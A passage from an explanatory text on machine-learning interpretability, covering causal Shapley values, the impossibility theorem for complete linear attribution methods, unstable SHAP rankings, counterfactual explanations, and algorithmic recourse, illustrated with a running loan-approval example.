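To calculate such values, someone has to supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables cause which. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) uses one to explain a model's output. It treats the known features as if someone had set them in the real world, rather than only on the form, and lets the effects spread to the other features. A feature can then get credit for affecting the output directly, through the model's formula, or indirectly, by changing another feature.

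Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Suppose it is 13°C on both an autumn day and a winter day. Marginal values give the two predictions the same explanation, based on temperature alone. Causal values also attribute part of each prediction to the season, because it affects the temperature. They think this is closer to how people explain events, since 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn.

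With the same method, the scores for a model that outputs x₁, when x₂ always equals it, depend on the graph:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if x₁ causes x₂ | 1 | 0 |
| Causal, if x₂ causes x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Causal, if something else causes both | 1 | 0 |

The model and the data are the same in every row. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates the graph from data by testing which features remain associated when others are held fixed. These tests can remove some connections and establish the direction of others, but if the only variables are two correlated features, they can't determine which causes the other. Martin and Haufe say that finding a valid graph often takes expert knowledge. A bank may well have that knowledge about salaries and savings. Nobody has a comparable graph for the pixels of an image, where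 the same pixel can show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next.

### A negative score on a rising curve

Scores can mislead even without correlated features. Suppose a model has one input, f(x) = x² − x, and we want to explain its output at x = 1. The baseline is −√0.6 or +√0.6, with equal probability. The output at x = 1 is 0, and the average output at the baseline is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Since there is only one feature, its score is 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 by completeness.

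The slope at x = 1 is 2x − 1 = +1. Someone who lowers x because its score is negative, expecting the output to rise, would see it fall to −0.09 at x = 0.9. Raising x to 1.1 increases the output to 0.11. With a single baseline of 0, the score would be 0, because f(0) = f(1) = 0, but the slope would still be +1. The score compares the output at the input with the output at the baseline, so it doesn't show how the output changes near the input, as the slope does.

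Many similar curves have the same problem. Bilodeau and colleagues consider the family ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. With the baseline above, the score at x = 1 is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau and colleagues' main theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a model's output rises or falls as one feature moves within a distance δ of an applicant's value. The investigator sees only the attribution scores and applies some test to them. Let specificity be the test's lowest chance of a correct answer across all models that follow a particular rising curve near the applicant, and sensitivity the lowest chance across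 all models that follow a particular falling one. A coin toss gets 0.5 for each. Always answering "rises" gets 1 and 0. Guesses like these always add up to 1, and the theorem proves that no test does better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The theorem makes two assumptions. First, the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest, as a population of applicants nearly always does. Second, the class of possible models must include models that behave as specified near the applicant and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

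The proof constructs different models that receive the same scores. It starts with a model that depends on only one feature. By linearity, the feature's score is the one it would get from its own curve, which by completeness is the output at the applicant minus the average output at the baseline. Bending the curve only at points further from the applicant, where part of the baseline lies, changes the average and therefore the score, but not the model's behaviour near the applicant. In the example above, lowering the output at −√0.6 by 2.4 would change the score from −0.6 to +0.6, and the slope at x = 1 would still be +1.

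Bending a curve in the right way can produce any score, so a rising curve and a falling curve can have the same score. A test that uses only the scores must give the same result for both curves. The AND and averaging models were an earlier example of different models with the same scores. By the theorem, such models can differ in exactly the respect the investigator wants to test.

The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the scores of attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. It doesn't show that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is how Sarpong and Commey summarise it. The theorem is also a worst-case result. It rules out a guarantee for all models in a rich class, but training might rarely produce the models for which the inference fails.

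### How the methods did on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random starts and explained 20 test examples. They found the right answers by running the network on 20 copies of the example, with one feature moved up and down by 10% of its range.

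They used the scores to decide whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, which someone seeking a better decision needs to know. They also used them to identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive, as an engineer would when looking for shortcuts.

SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On some of the tabular tasks, the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) did much better than chance. On images, every method was close to chance. Integrated gradients generally worked better with a baseline that set every feature to its minimum than with one that set every feature to its mean, but Bilodeau and colleagues saw no way to know this in advance.

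The tabular results are more informative than the image results, because each image test changed a single pixel, while people usually read a saliency map by region. The tasks also favoured gradients and LIME, because they tested behaviour near the input. The experiments show that people shouldn't use SHAP to decide whether to raise or lower a feature's value, but they don't show that SHAP is bad at comparing an applicant with a population, which is what it does.

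### Simpler models and direct queries

Restricting the model can avoid the problem. For a linear model, dividing a marginal score by the feature's distance from its average recovers the weight, and the weight gives the effect of any edit. Milder restrictions may not be enough. The family ax² − x is too simple for the theorem to apply, yet the signs of the score and the effect still disagree about 30% of the time. Limiting how steeply a model's output can change doesn't help either, because the proof still works with gently sloping pieces.

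Another way is to change the input and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works for detecting sensitivity, provided that someone knows a limit L on how steeply the output can change. The tester tries n random values of the feature within δ of its current value and reports that the model is sensitive if the output ever changes by more than a threshold ε. The test never raises a false alarm about a model whose output stays constant. It detects a sensitive model with probability at least

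1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a threshold of 0.01 and changes of up to 0.05, five runs give a detection rate of about 92%. But the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that have to change together. For a watermark made of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 runs. An engineer who suspects a particular watermark can avoid most of these runs by erasing the whole mark and running the model once, although that tests only one change.

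Direct queries settle what the model does with an edited form, but not what would happen if the applicant really earned more.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Retraining a model can change which feature ranks first. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features are correlated, a ranking can't simultaneously agree with each model's own scores, stay the same across retrained models, and put every pair of features in order. For example, if one model scores income above savings and another scores savings above income, any fixed ranking of the two must contradict one of the models.

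Caraker and colleagues measured how often retraining a model changes which of two correlated features ranks higher. They used XGBoost, a popular program that builds a sequence of decision trees, to train 20 models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed. They ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and looked at pairs with a correlation above 0.5. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for any such pair, more than 10% of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. By this measure, 52 of the 77 datasets (68%) were unstable.

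The 68% is a share of datasets, and a dataset counted as unstable if it had even one unstable feature pair. This probably explains part of why 93% of datasets with 20 or more features were unstable, compared with 35% of smaller ones. The models also trained on random subsets of the rows and columns. When Caraker and colleagues turned this sampling off, retraining on the same data gave identical rankings every time. They argue that the true share is above 68% because a test with 20 models can miss some instability, but they give two different figures for the chance of detecting it, so the size of any correction is unclear.

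In a well-known breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour cells, worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98. Of 50 models, 48% ranked them in the opposite order from the rest. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, the main reason given for a denial depended on which of 25 models the lender used for 43.2% of the denied applicants.

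Feature rankings are unstable when features are both correlated and similarly important. In data from Lending Club, an online lender, applicants' age and the length of their credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much in models trained on that data, so small changes in training couldn't reverse their order. None of the other correlated pairs was unstable either.

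Caraker and colleagues' remedy is to train many models, average their absolute SHAP values, and report a tie when two features can't be separated. On a German credit dataset, averaging 25 models reduced the disagreement for one pair from 40% to 0%. Averaging worked less well on Taiwanese credit card data, where the bills for two neighbouring months still swapped ranks 16% of the time with 25 models.

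The choice of model can also help. Chen and colleagues found that Elastic Net, a linear method that spreads weight across correlated features, gave some of the benefit of conditional values in their gene experiment, even with marginal scores. Unlike averaging, which changes only the explanation, using Elastic Net changes the predictive model.

Averaging scores across retrained models can mislead the person who receives the explanation. Suppose half of the retrained models use only income in dollars and half use only income in euros. For the applicant at (1, 1), their marginal scores are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average to (0.5, 0.5), the same as the conditional values. The average stably describes what models trained on this data tend to use, but it is wrong about every one of them. An applicant who wants to know why the bank's current model denied the loan needs that model's scores. The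 bank would have to test some changes to find out which one would reverse the decision.

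## Counterfactual explanations: the smallest input change that alters the decision

To tell the denied applicant what would have reversed the decision, a bank has to find an input that the loan model would approve. The model approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least 8, and this applicant, with income 5 and savings 1, is 2 short. Income 6 with savings 2 would be enough, as would income 7 with savings 1 or income 5 with savings 3. Wachter and colleagues hold that an ideal counterfactual explanation changes the values as little as possible, so the bank must decide which of these changes is smallest.

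### The objective

Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the parameters. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the input x′:

min over x′, max over λ:  λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output f(x′) that misses the desired output y′. The second is the distance between the new input x′ and the original x. The number λ sets how much the prediction matters relative to the distance, and the software raises it in steps until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

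Suppose y′ = 0 for the denied applicant and d is the sum of the squared changes. With λ = 2, the best input is income 5.5 and savings 1.5, which still scores −0.5. With λ = 18 it is 5.9 and 1.9, scoring −0.1, and with λ = 198 it is 5.99 and 1.99, scoring −0.01. As λ grows, the best input approaches (6, 2) but stays on the side where the bank denies the loan, so in practice the bank should set y′ slightly above 0.

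Wachter and colleagues find counterfactuals with the same gradient-based optimisers that train neural networks. Their definition of a counterfactual refers only to inputs and outputs, but gradient-based search needs white-box access to the model. For models without useful gradients, such as decision trees, many programs use evolutionary search, which makes random changes to a set of candidates, keeps the best, and needs only black-box access.

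### How distance picks the answer

The loan model has three obvious candidate counterfactuals, and their order depends on the distance measure. The distance in the last column is the sum of the changes, each divided by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical applicant's value is from the median. Suppose this deviation is 2 for income and 1 for savings.

| Changed applicant | Fields changed | Straight-line distance | Sum of changes | Sum of rescaled changes |
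|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income 6, savings 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Income 7, savings 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Income 5, savings 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Measured by straight-line distance, the smallest change is to alter both fields a little. Measured by the plain sum, all three changes are the same size. Wachter and colleagues recommend the rescaled sum as a first choice. It makes raising income alone the smallest change, because incomes vary more and so a given change in income counts as smaller.

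Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance matters with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for the smallest change that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled squared distance, the search mostly changed the previous grade average, because grade averages span only a few points and exam scores span dozens. One student would have needed a grade average of −1.6, and another 8.4. With the rescaled sum, the search left the grade averages as they were and changed the exam scores instead.

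### Sparse, plausible and diverse answers

*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) describes a common pattern in search methods, in which the designer writes a loss that combines the desired properties and then optimises it. Besides closeness, three properties come up repeatedly.

A sparse counterfactual changes few features, which makes it easier to read. Measuring distance as the sum of absolute changes encourages sparsity. In the loan model, one unit of rescaled distance raises the score by 1 point if the change is to income and by 0.5 if it is to savings, so the closest counterfactual changes only income. The random version of DiCE, a widely used program, searches for sparse counterfactuals more directly. It replaces one feature with a value from another training example, then tries two features, then three, and stops at the first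 combination that changes the decision (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*).

A plausible counterfactual resembles real data. The law school search at first gave students fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 or 1. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result. This fix can still produce unlikely combinations of permitted values. To make them less likely, C-CHVAE trains a network to compress each record into a few numbers and rebuild records from them, then searches over those numbers. The rebuilt record tends to resemble the training data, but how closely depends on how well the network has learned the patterns in that data. Even when a change is plausible, the applicant may be unable to make it.

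Diversity means that the counterfactuals in a set should differ from one another. Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the different solutions. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals, because a single one may depend on a fact the person can't change, even when changing another fact would also alter the decision.

### How hard the search is

For the loan model, a line of algebra gives the closest approved input. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects proofs of how hard the problem is for other models. Fast algorithms exist for single linear classifiers and single decision trees. For neural networks with the common ReLU units, the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem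 is at least as hard for collections of decision trees. Requiring plausibility can make it NP-complete even for a linear classifier, if a neural network judges what is plausible.

Even a nearly optimal counterfactual can be hard to compute. Artelt and colleagues prove that, for neural networks with a single hidden layer, no fast algorithm can guarantee a value of Wachter's objective within any fixed factor of the best one, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the network. The proof assumes that inputs are binary and that P ≠ NP, the standard conjecture that some problems with easily checked answers have no fast solution. The same result holds for sums of decision trees and for classifiers that copy the labels of the nearest training examples.

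These are worst-case results, and for continuous inputs such as income the question is largely open. Artelt and colleagues accept that ordinary search methods often find useful counterfactuals. But the "nearest" counterfactual a program reports for a neural network is usually just the nearest one it found, and a failed search doesn't prove that there is none. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) describes a rejected credit applicant for whom one algorithm found no counterfactual, although several others did.

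### Properties that cannot hold together

No method can have every desirable property, even with unlimited computing time. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, state nine such properties as axioms and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, no method can always return an explanation, use only values the applicant doesn't already have, and also guarantee a different decision for everyone who has those values.

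Suppose a bank approves applications on which exactly one of two boxes is ticked, and an applicant has ticked neither. Ticking either box would win this applicant approval, but a tick in that box doesn't guarantee approval for everyone, because the bank rejects people who tick both. The method must either return nothing or give up the guarantee.

Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods do not provide the guarantee. The denied loan applicant would be approved with savings of 3, but someone with savings of 3 and income of 4 would score −0.5. A counterfactual therefore describes one applicant's case and may not hold for others.

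The axioms also lead to a different kind of explanation, which identifies a part of the current input where any other value would change the decision. Amgoud and Cooper think these "necessary reasons" suit people better because they are shorter, but they base this on earlier psychology research and did not test it themselves. The loan applicant has no such explanation, because lower income or savings would still lead to denial.

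### Three things that resemble a counterfactual explanation

**Adversarial examples.** An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model err. Wachter and colleagues call the output of DeepFool, a well-known attack, a counterfactual "by a different name", because DeepFool also looks for the smallest change that alters the classification. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* that, under suitable settings, DeepFool and Wachter's method give the same answer when the model is locally linear. DeepFool divides the score still needed to change the decision by the squared length of the gradient, then multiplies the result by the gradient. For the loan applicant this is (1 / 0.5) × (0.5, 0.5) = (1, 1), which again gives income 6 and savings 2.

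*Semantics and explanation* (2020) treats counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples as formally equivalent, because both searches seek the closest input with a different classification. It says the difference is whether the input features mean anything to people. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. A perfect classifier of handwritten digits would have counterfactuals, such as a 3 redrawn until it really is a 9, but no adversarial examples.

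Freiesleben's distinction is easier to apply to digits than to loans, because people can look at an altered image and name the digit, but nobody knows whether an imaginary applicant with income 6 and savings 2 would repay. Freiesleben also explains why a plain counterfactual search on images often produces adversarial examples. Training images of different classes lie far apart, so an image that is close to a photograph but classified differently is probably unlike any the model was trained on. The model is unreliable on such inputs.

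Models with identical attributions can have different counterfactuals. The AND and OR models have the same Shapley values when both features are present, but removing one feature changes only the AND model's output. However, a counterfactual that raises savings to 3 gives no information about income, even though income has the same weight in the loan model.

**Causal counterfactuals.** In causality research, a counterfactual describes what would have happened to a particular person if something in their past had been different. Researchers start from what happened, change one variable by intervention, and use a structural causal model to work out the consequences. Bjøru and colleagues call the explanations in this section "contrastive" to avoid confusion with this meaning.

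Suppose savings = 0.3 × income + u, where u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings. The applicant's income of 5 and savings of 1 imply u = −0.5. If the applicant had earned 6.6, their savings would have been 1.48 and their score 0.04, enough for approval. Changing the income input to 6.6 but leaving savings at 1 gives a score of −0.2, so the bank would still deny the loan.

### One decision, many accounts

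If we measure distance as the plain sum of changes, "your income was too low" and "your savings were too low" describe equally close counterfactuals for the same applicant. Both explanations are true of the model, and the bank chooses which one to send. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, warn that such explanations give decision makers unchecked power.

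Different algorithms can produce very different counterfactuals for the same decision. For the rejected credit applicant in Goethals and colleagues' example, one algorithm changed only the bank account field, another changed only the amount of other investments, and a third changed all 14 fields, including sex. Switching algorithms could therefore add any field to the explanation or remove it.

Hinns and colleagues show how a lender could use its choice of distance measure to hide discrimination. Their imaginary applicant is a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. One counterfactual raises her income to €28,000 and changes her gender to male. Another raises her income to €26,000, makes her job permanent and adds a year to her age. The first changes fewer features, but the second is slightly closer by straight-line distance on rescaled features (1.025 against 1.044).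 A lender who looks at both counterfactuals first can then announce the distance measure that keeps gender out of the explanation.

Catching this is difficult even for an auditor who has the lender's code and random seeds. In an experiment on census data, Hinns and colleagues ran DiCE ten times for each person and simulated a provider who claimed to report the counterfactual with the fewest changes but secretly avoided changes to sex, relationship and marital status. The results for the first ten people didn't expose the provider, because an equally sparse alternative was always available. The provider passed over a sparser counterfactual for 8 of the first 100 people. An auditor also can't see runs the provider never disclosed. Hinns and colleagues therefore favour standard procedures over attempts to detect selection afterwards. Fixing the distance before the search would at least prevent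 the trick with the two distances.

### What engineers use counterfactuals for

Having many counterfactuals helps engineers debug their own models. Each one gives a point on or just beyond the decision boundary, and points from many starting inputs show where the boundary lies. Freiesleben describes counterfactuals for a digit classifier in which the lower-left stroke separates a 6 from a 5, which is sensible. If a counterfactual for a loan model added two pets to the application, the engineer would have found that the model relies on a feature that shouldn't matter.

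Counterfactuals can also show that a decision depends on a protected attribute. In the law school data, the closest counterfactuals for both black students shown changed their race to white and raised their exam scores. Since every change adds to the distance, a needless change of race would not appear in the closest counterfactual. But search programs don't always find the closest one, and Freiesleben points out that a slightly more distant input may include a change of gender that has no effect on the prediction. Engineers should therefore undo each change separately and rerun the model.

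To test whether race alone flips a decision, the engineer can edit only that field in every record, without a search, and count how many decisions change. If none do, editing the field doesn't alter these decisions, but other fields could still carry information about race. Wachter and colleagues also warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. They expect large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic bias.

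Engineers can use a counterfactual and its original as a test case. The bank could store the denied applicant at (5, 1) with the approved one at (6, 2) and run the model on both after every update. If both now get the same decision, the boundary has moved, and someone has to decide whether that change is correct. Engineers can also search for counterfactuals that shouldn't exist, such as one where increasing an approved applicant's savings leads the model to reject them.

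The simplest way to edit text is to delete words. Wachter and colleagues describe an early method that removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult". A developer can do the same with a language model's prompt, using the number of edited words as the distance. For a 50-word prompt, trying every deletion of one or two words takes 1,275 runs, while trying every set of deletions would take about a quadrillion. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the developer should compare the probabilities of the answers, or repeat each run, before concluding that the edit caused a new answer.

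The developer also has to judge whether the edit should have mattered. Deleting "not" from "do not issue a refund" should change what a customer service model does. But if changing only the name on a CV makes a hiring model reject a candidate it had recommended, the edit has exposed a fault.

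## Recourse: when the suggested change can be carried out

Recourse means actions a person can take to get a better decision. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that the model would approve, but doesn't show that the applicant can achieve it. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved their loan if their income had been $70,000 instead of $50,000. This can fail as advice in four ways. The applicant may have no way to earn $20,000 more. The raise may also change their savings, so that $20,000 is more or less than they need. The bank may have replaced its model by the time they reapply. Or the applicant may get the loan and then default, because the change improved their score without making repayment more likely.

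### Changes a person can make

Wachter and colleagues' search penalises distance but treats every field as open to change. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, add an action set A(x), which contains every change that a person with features x could make. They then solve

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

where a lists the change to each feature and +1 is the decision the person wants. The action set keeps immutable features, such as age group or race, at their current values. Other features can move in only one direction, since people can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. The set also excludes nonsense such as half a credit card.

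To compare a change in dollars with a change in months, Ustun and colleagues measure cost in percentiles of the population. For audits they use the largest shift in any feature:

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Here Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is v or lower. A cost of 0.25 means the person must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles. For advice to applicants, they prefer a logarithmic cost, which is higher for the same percentile change near the top of the distribution. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income costs 0.69, compared with 0.11 for moving from the 50th to the 55th.

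For a linear model, standard optimisation software can find the easiest action that would change the decision, or prove that none exists, in under a tenth of a second. Repeating the search while excluding combinations of features already used gives a list of options, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. One person denied credit could make a recent payment of $790 instead of $0, or pay $515 and have one more month with a zero balance.

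Ordinary modelling choices can take recourse away. Ustun and colleagues trained several models on data from 30,000 credit card holders, with increasingly strong penalties for using many features. The error rate hardly changed, but the stronger penalties left some people without recourse and raised the median cost for the others from 0.20 to 0.39. Those without recourse were held back by a feature they could not change, which recorded whether they had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults instead.

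### People whom no permitted change helps

*Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) extended this check to any type of model. The method lists every input a person could reach through permitted actions and runs the model on each. If the model denies all of them, the person has no recourse.

Their smallest example has two yes-or-no features: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes. The most accurate classifier for the example data denies the 42 of 150 people who have a yes for both. These people can't change either feature, so they have no way to reverse the denial.

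Kothari and colleagues then tested three types of model on three credit datasets. They imposed only indisputable constraints, such as requiring age to increase whenever the length of account history does.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| heloc (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 22.3% | 31.3% |
| german (1,000 people) | 7.4% | 7.1% | 28.6% |
| givemecredit (120,268 people) | 15.6% | 16.5% | 0.2% |

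Each figure is the share of denied applicants without recourse. On heloc, XGBoost and the random forest were about equally accurate, so a lender could have lowered this share by choosing XGBoost. On givemecredit, the random forest had the lower share, so a lender has to test its own models. Real applicants also face constraints that no dataset records, which suggests that the true shares are higher. The method works only on features with a limited number of values, so Kothari and colleagues first grouped the continuous ones into bands.

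Common search programs can suggest changes that applicants cannot make and miss changes that they can. For applicants whom XGBoost denied on the heloc dataset, DiCE proposed an impossible change to 42.1% and found no change for another 21.1% who did have an option. Simple constraints are not enough to rule out impossible changes. When Kothari and colleagues required only that some features take whole numbers and that others change in one direction, about 99% of the applicants denied by logistic regression seemed to have recourse, when only 77.8% did.

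Attribution scores are a poor substitute for this check. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), 92.7% of LIME explanations and 77.3% of SHAP explanations on the heloc dataset named no single feature that the applicant could change to get approval. Only 41% of the applicants denied by a logistic regression had such a feature, so the model may be partly responsible for this failure.

A lender can also test everyone in its records and still miss future applicants who would have no recourse. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, search for ranges of feature values in which nobody has recourse. They compared this with checking individual records in 155 subgroups of the heloc data. In 37.4% of the subgroups, everyone in the records had recourse but some possible applicants did not. Some of those people may never apply, but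 a lender would want to know about them before it starts using the model.

Their method works on linear models and needs no personal data, so they could apply it to Pennsylvania's published sentencing risk score. They found two groups, defined only by age and sex, whose members could never score below 5, the limit for low risk, even if their entire criminal history were different.

For more complicated models, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, replace the full list of reachable inputs with a random sample. If none of 299 sampled changes works, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of permitted changes would. They applied this 1% threshold to a model trained on 29,400 New York defendants. Of the people it predicted would be rearrested, 17.3% had fixed predictions even if they could "clear" their criminal history, mainly because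 of their age at release and a record of drug abuse. Defendants can't really erase their arrests, so this test is mainly useful for learning what the model relies on, rather than for advising them. Sampling can miss a rare change that works, so it can't prove that none exists, as a complete list can.

### When one change causes another

Even a permitted change may have side effects, as when a raise also increased savings in the earlier structural causal models. Suppose now that this applicant saves half of any extra income:

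savings = 0.5 × income + u

Karimi and colleagues predict the result of an action in three steps, which they take from the causality researcher Judea Pearl.

1. **Abduction** uses the applicant's present situation to work out u, everything else that affects their savings. With income 5 and savings 1, u = 1 − 2.5 = −1.5.
2. **Action** sets income to its new value, 5 + r, and leaves the equation for savings in place.
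3. **Prediction** computes what follows: savings become 0.5 × (5 + r) − 1.5 = 1 + 0.5r.

The bank approves when income and savings, in units of $10,000, add up to 8. A raise of r also increases savings by 0.5r, which brings the total to 6 + 1.5r, so r must be 1.333, a raise of $13,333. Using the model alone gives $20,000, because changing only the income field leaves savings at 1.

Side effects can also make the advice too weak. If the better-paid job is in another city and moving costs $5,000, the applicant ends up with income 7 and savings 0.5. The score is −0.25 and the bank denies the loan again. Karimi and colleagues describe a farming team that moves a rice paddy uphill because a model predicts a better harvest there. The temperature also drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of height, so the harvest may not improve.

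Karimi and colleagues prove that changing only the fields named in a counterfactual produces that counterfactual, in general, only if those fields affect no others. A person could try to keep the other fields from changing, but that also takes effort, and few people would want to keep their savings from growing after a raise. The paper therefore searches for the action that takes the least effort rather than the input closest to the current one. If the causal equations are right, this action never takes more effort than acting on the counterfactual.

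In a German credit dataset, the nearest counterfactual for a 32-year-old man was to be six years older. Karimi and colleagues' causal method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the loan by two months. By their measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took on average 39% more effort than following the causal method with a logistic regression, and 65% more with a decision tree. But they had estimated the causal equations by fitting straight lines to the data, and they calculated these differences as if those lines were correct.

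Causal equations also change what belongs in the action set. People can't directly change their credit score, but it may rise when they pay off debts. A program that treats the score as fixed will miss options that depend on raising it. Karimi and colleagues separate features that can never change, such as race, from those that change only as a result of something else.

### What a bank can promise with partial knowledge

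The $13,333 figure depends on the 0.5 in the savings equation, which a bank would have to estimate. If the bank knows only that the applicant saves between 30% and 50% of any extra income, the required raise is between $13,333 and $15,385 (2/1.3 units), and the bank can safely recommend the higher figure. If it knows only that a raise won't reduce the applicant's savings, the safe figure is the original $20,000.

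Collecting more data won't always narrow the range. In *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove that if an action affects other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations, however much data they have. For example, an experimenter might give raises to a random half of a group and find that savings of 0, 1 and 2 are equally common in both halves afterwards. The raise may have affected nobody's savings, or it may have moved everyone who would have had 0 to 2 and everyone who would have had 2 to 0. The totals are the same either way, and the experimenter can't tell which happened because they never observe the same person both with and without the raise.

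The proof rules out guarantees, but a bank can still recommend actions that will probably work. One of the paper's two methods averages over many possible equations, assuming that the unobserved part is additive and normally distributed. It then chooses an action whose expected result exceeds the threshold by a margin. The other method drops those assumptions and estimates what would happen on average to people who resemble the applicant.

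On partly simulated loan data, when the lender used logistic regression, actions based on a single set of linear equations worked for only 19% of applicants. The smallest change that should win approval stops right at the decision boundary, so a small error can make it fail. Averaging over many equations worked for every applicant, but increased the average change from 15.4% to 18.0% of the features' ranges. Averaging over similar people worked for 93% or 94%, with an average change of about 22% to 24%. The 19% success rate was the worst in the experiment, and the same linear equations worked for 94% of applicants when the lender used a random forest. Every method was given a correct causal graph, which a real bank might get wrong.

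### Reapplying to a different model

By the time the applicant has saved the money, the bank may have retrained its model. Suppose the applicant reaches income 6 and savings 2, but both weights have fallen from 0.5 to 0.475. The score is now 0.475 × 8 − 4 = −0.2, and the bank denies the loan.

Changes in the training data can greatly alter recourse. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on 112,500 people and another on the same data without the 14,380 people under 35. They adjusted both models to approve 10% of people. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 with the full data and 0.66 without their age group. The changes suggested using the first model would probably have been far too small to get many young people approved by the second. Kothari and colleagues found that equally accurate models can leave very different sets of people without recourse, so switching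 models could remove an option that someone is already pursuing. Neither study measured how often advice stops working after a routine update or followed real applicants who acted on advice and reapplied.

The advice can itself cause the model to change. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes an insurer whose model gives minivan owners a lower risk score because careful drivers tend to buy minivans. Suppose 100 owners make 5 claims a year between them. Then 100 riskier drivers, who together make 20, buy minivans to get a better rate. The claim rate among owners rises from 5% to 12.5%, and the next model will reduce the risk score less for owning a minivan.

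A bank can build in a margin. If it expects each weight to fall by no more than 5%, income and savings need to add up to 4/0.475, or about 8.42. The applicant then has to find about $24,200 instead of $20,000, and still isn't protected against larger changes. Wachter and colleagues suggested that lenders guarantee the decision for a set period if the applicant meets the stated conditions. This seems better for the applicant, because the bank controls when its model changes and can bear the risk. The guarantee may be expensive if loans are limited. König and colleagues point out that when many people improve and compete for a scarce good, the threshold may rise even though their improvements are real.

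### Better scores and better borrowers

Buying a minivan changes the prediction without making anyone a safer driver. Researchers distinguish this kind of change, called gaming, from improvement, which changes both the prediction and the outcome. Lists of recourse options can contain both. For a man in the German credit data, one option from Ustun and colleagues' software was to take a smaller, shorter loan and get a telephone. A list for a 28-year-old in another dataset included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none.

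König and colleagues argue that lenders should recommend only actions that would improve the outcome as well as the score. This benefits the lender and also protects applicants, because a retrained model is less likely to penalise a change that makes repayment more likely. To check an action fully, the lender needs causal equations for repayment. König and colleagues also offer a weaker rule that needs only a causal graph and allows actions only on the causes of repayment. Under that rule, the lender could recommend paying off debt but not getting a telephone. Their paper contains no experiments, but it proves that the weaker rule gives real improvement if the model predicts perfectly and stays accurate after the changes. No actual credit model can be guaranteed to meet those conditions.

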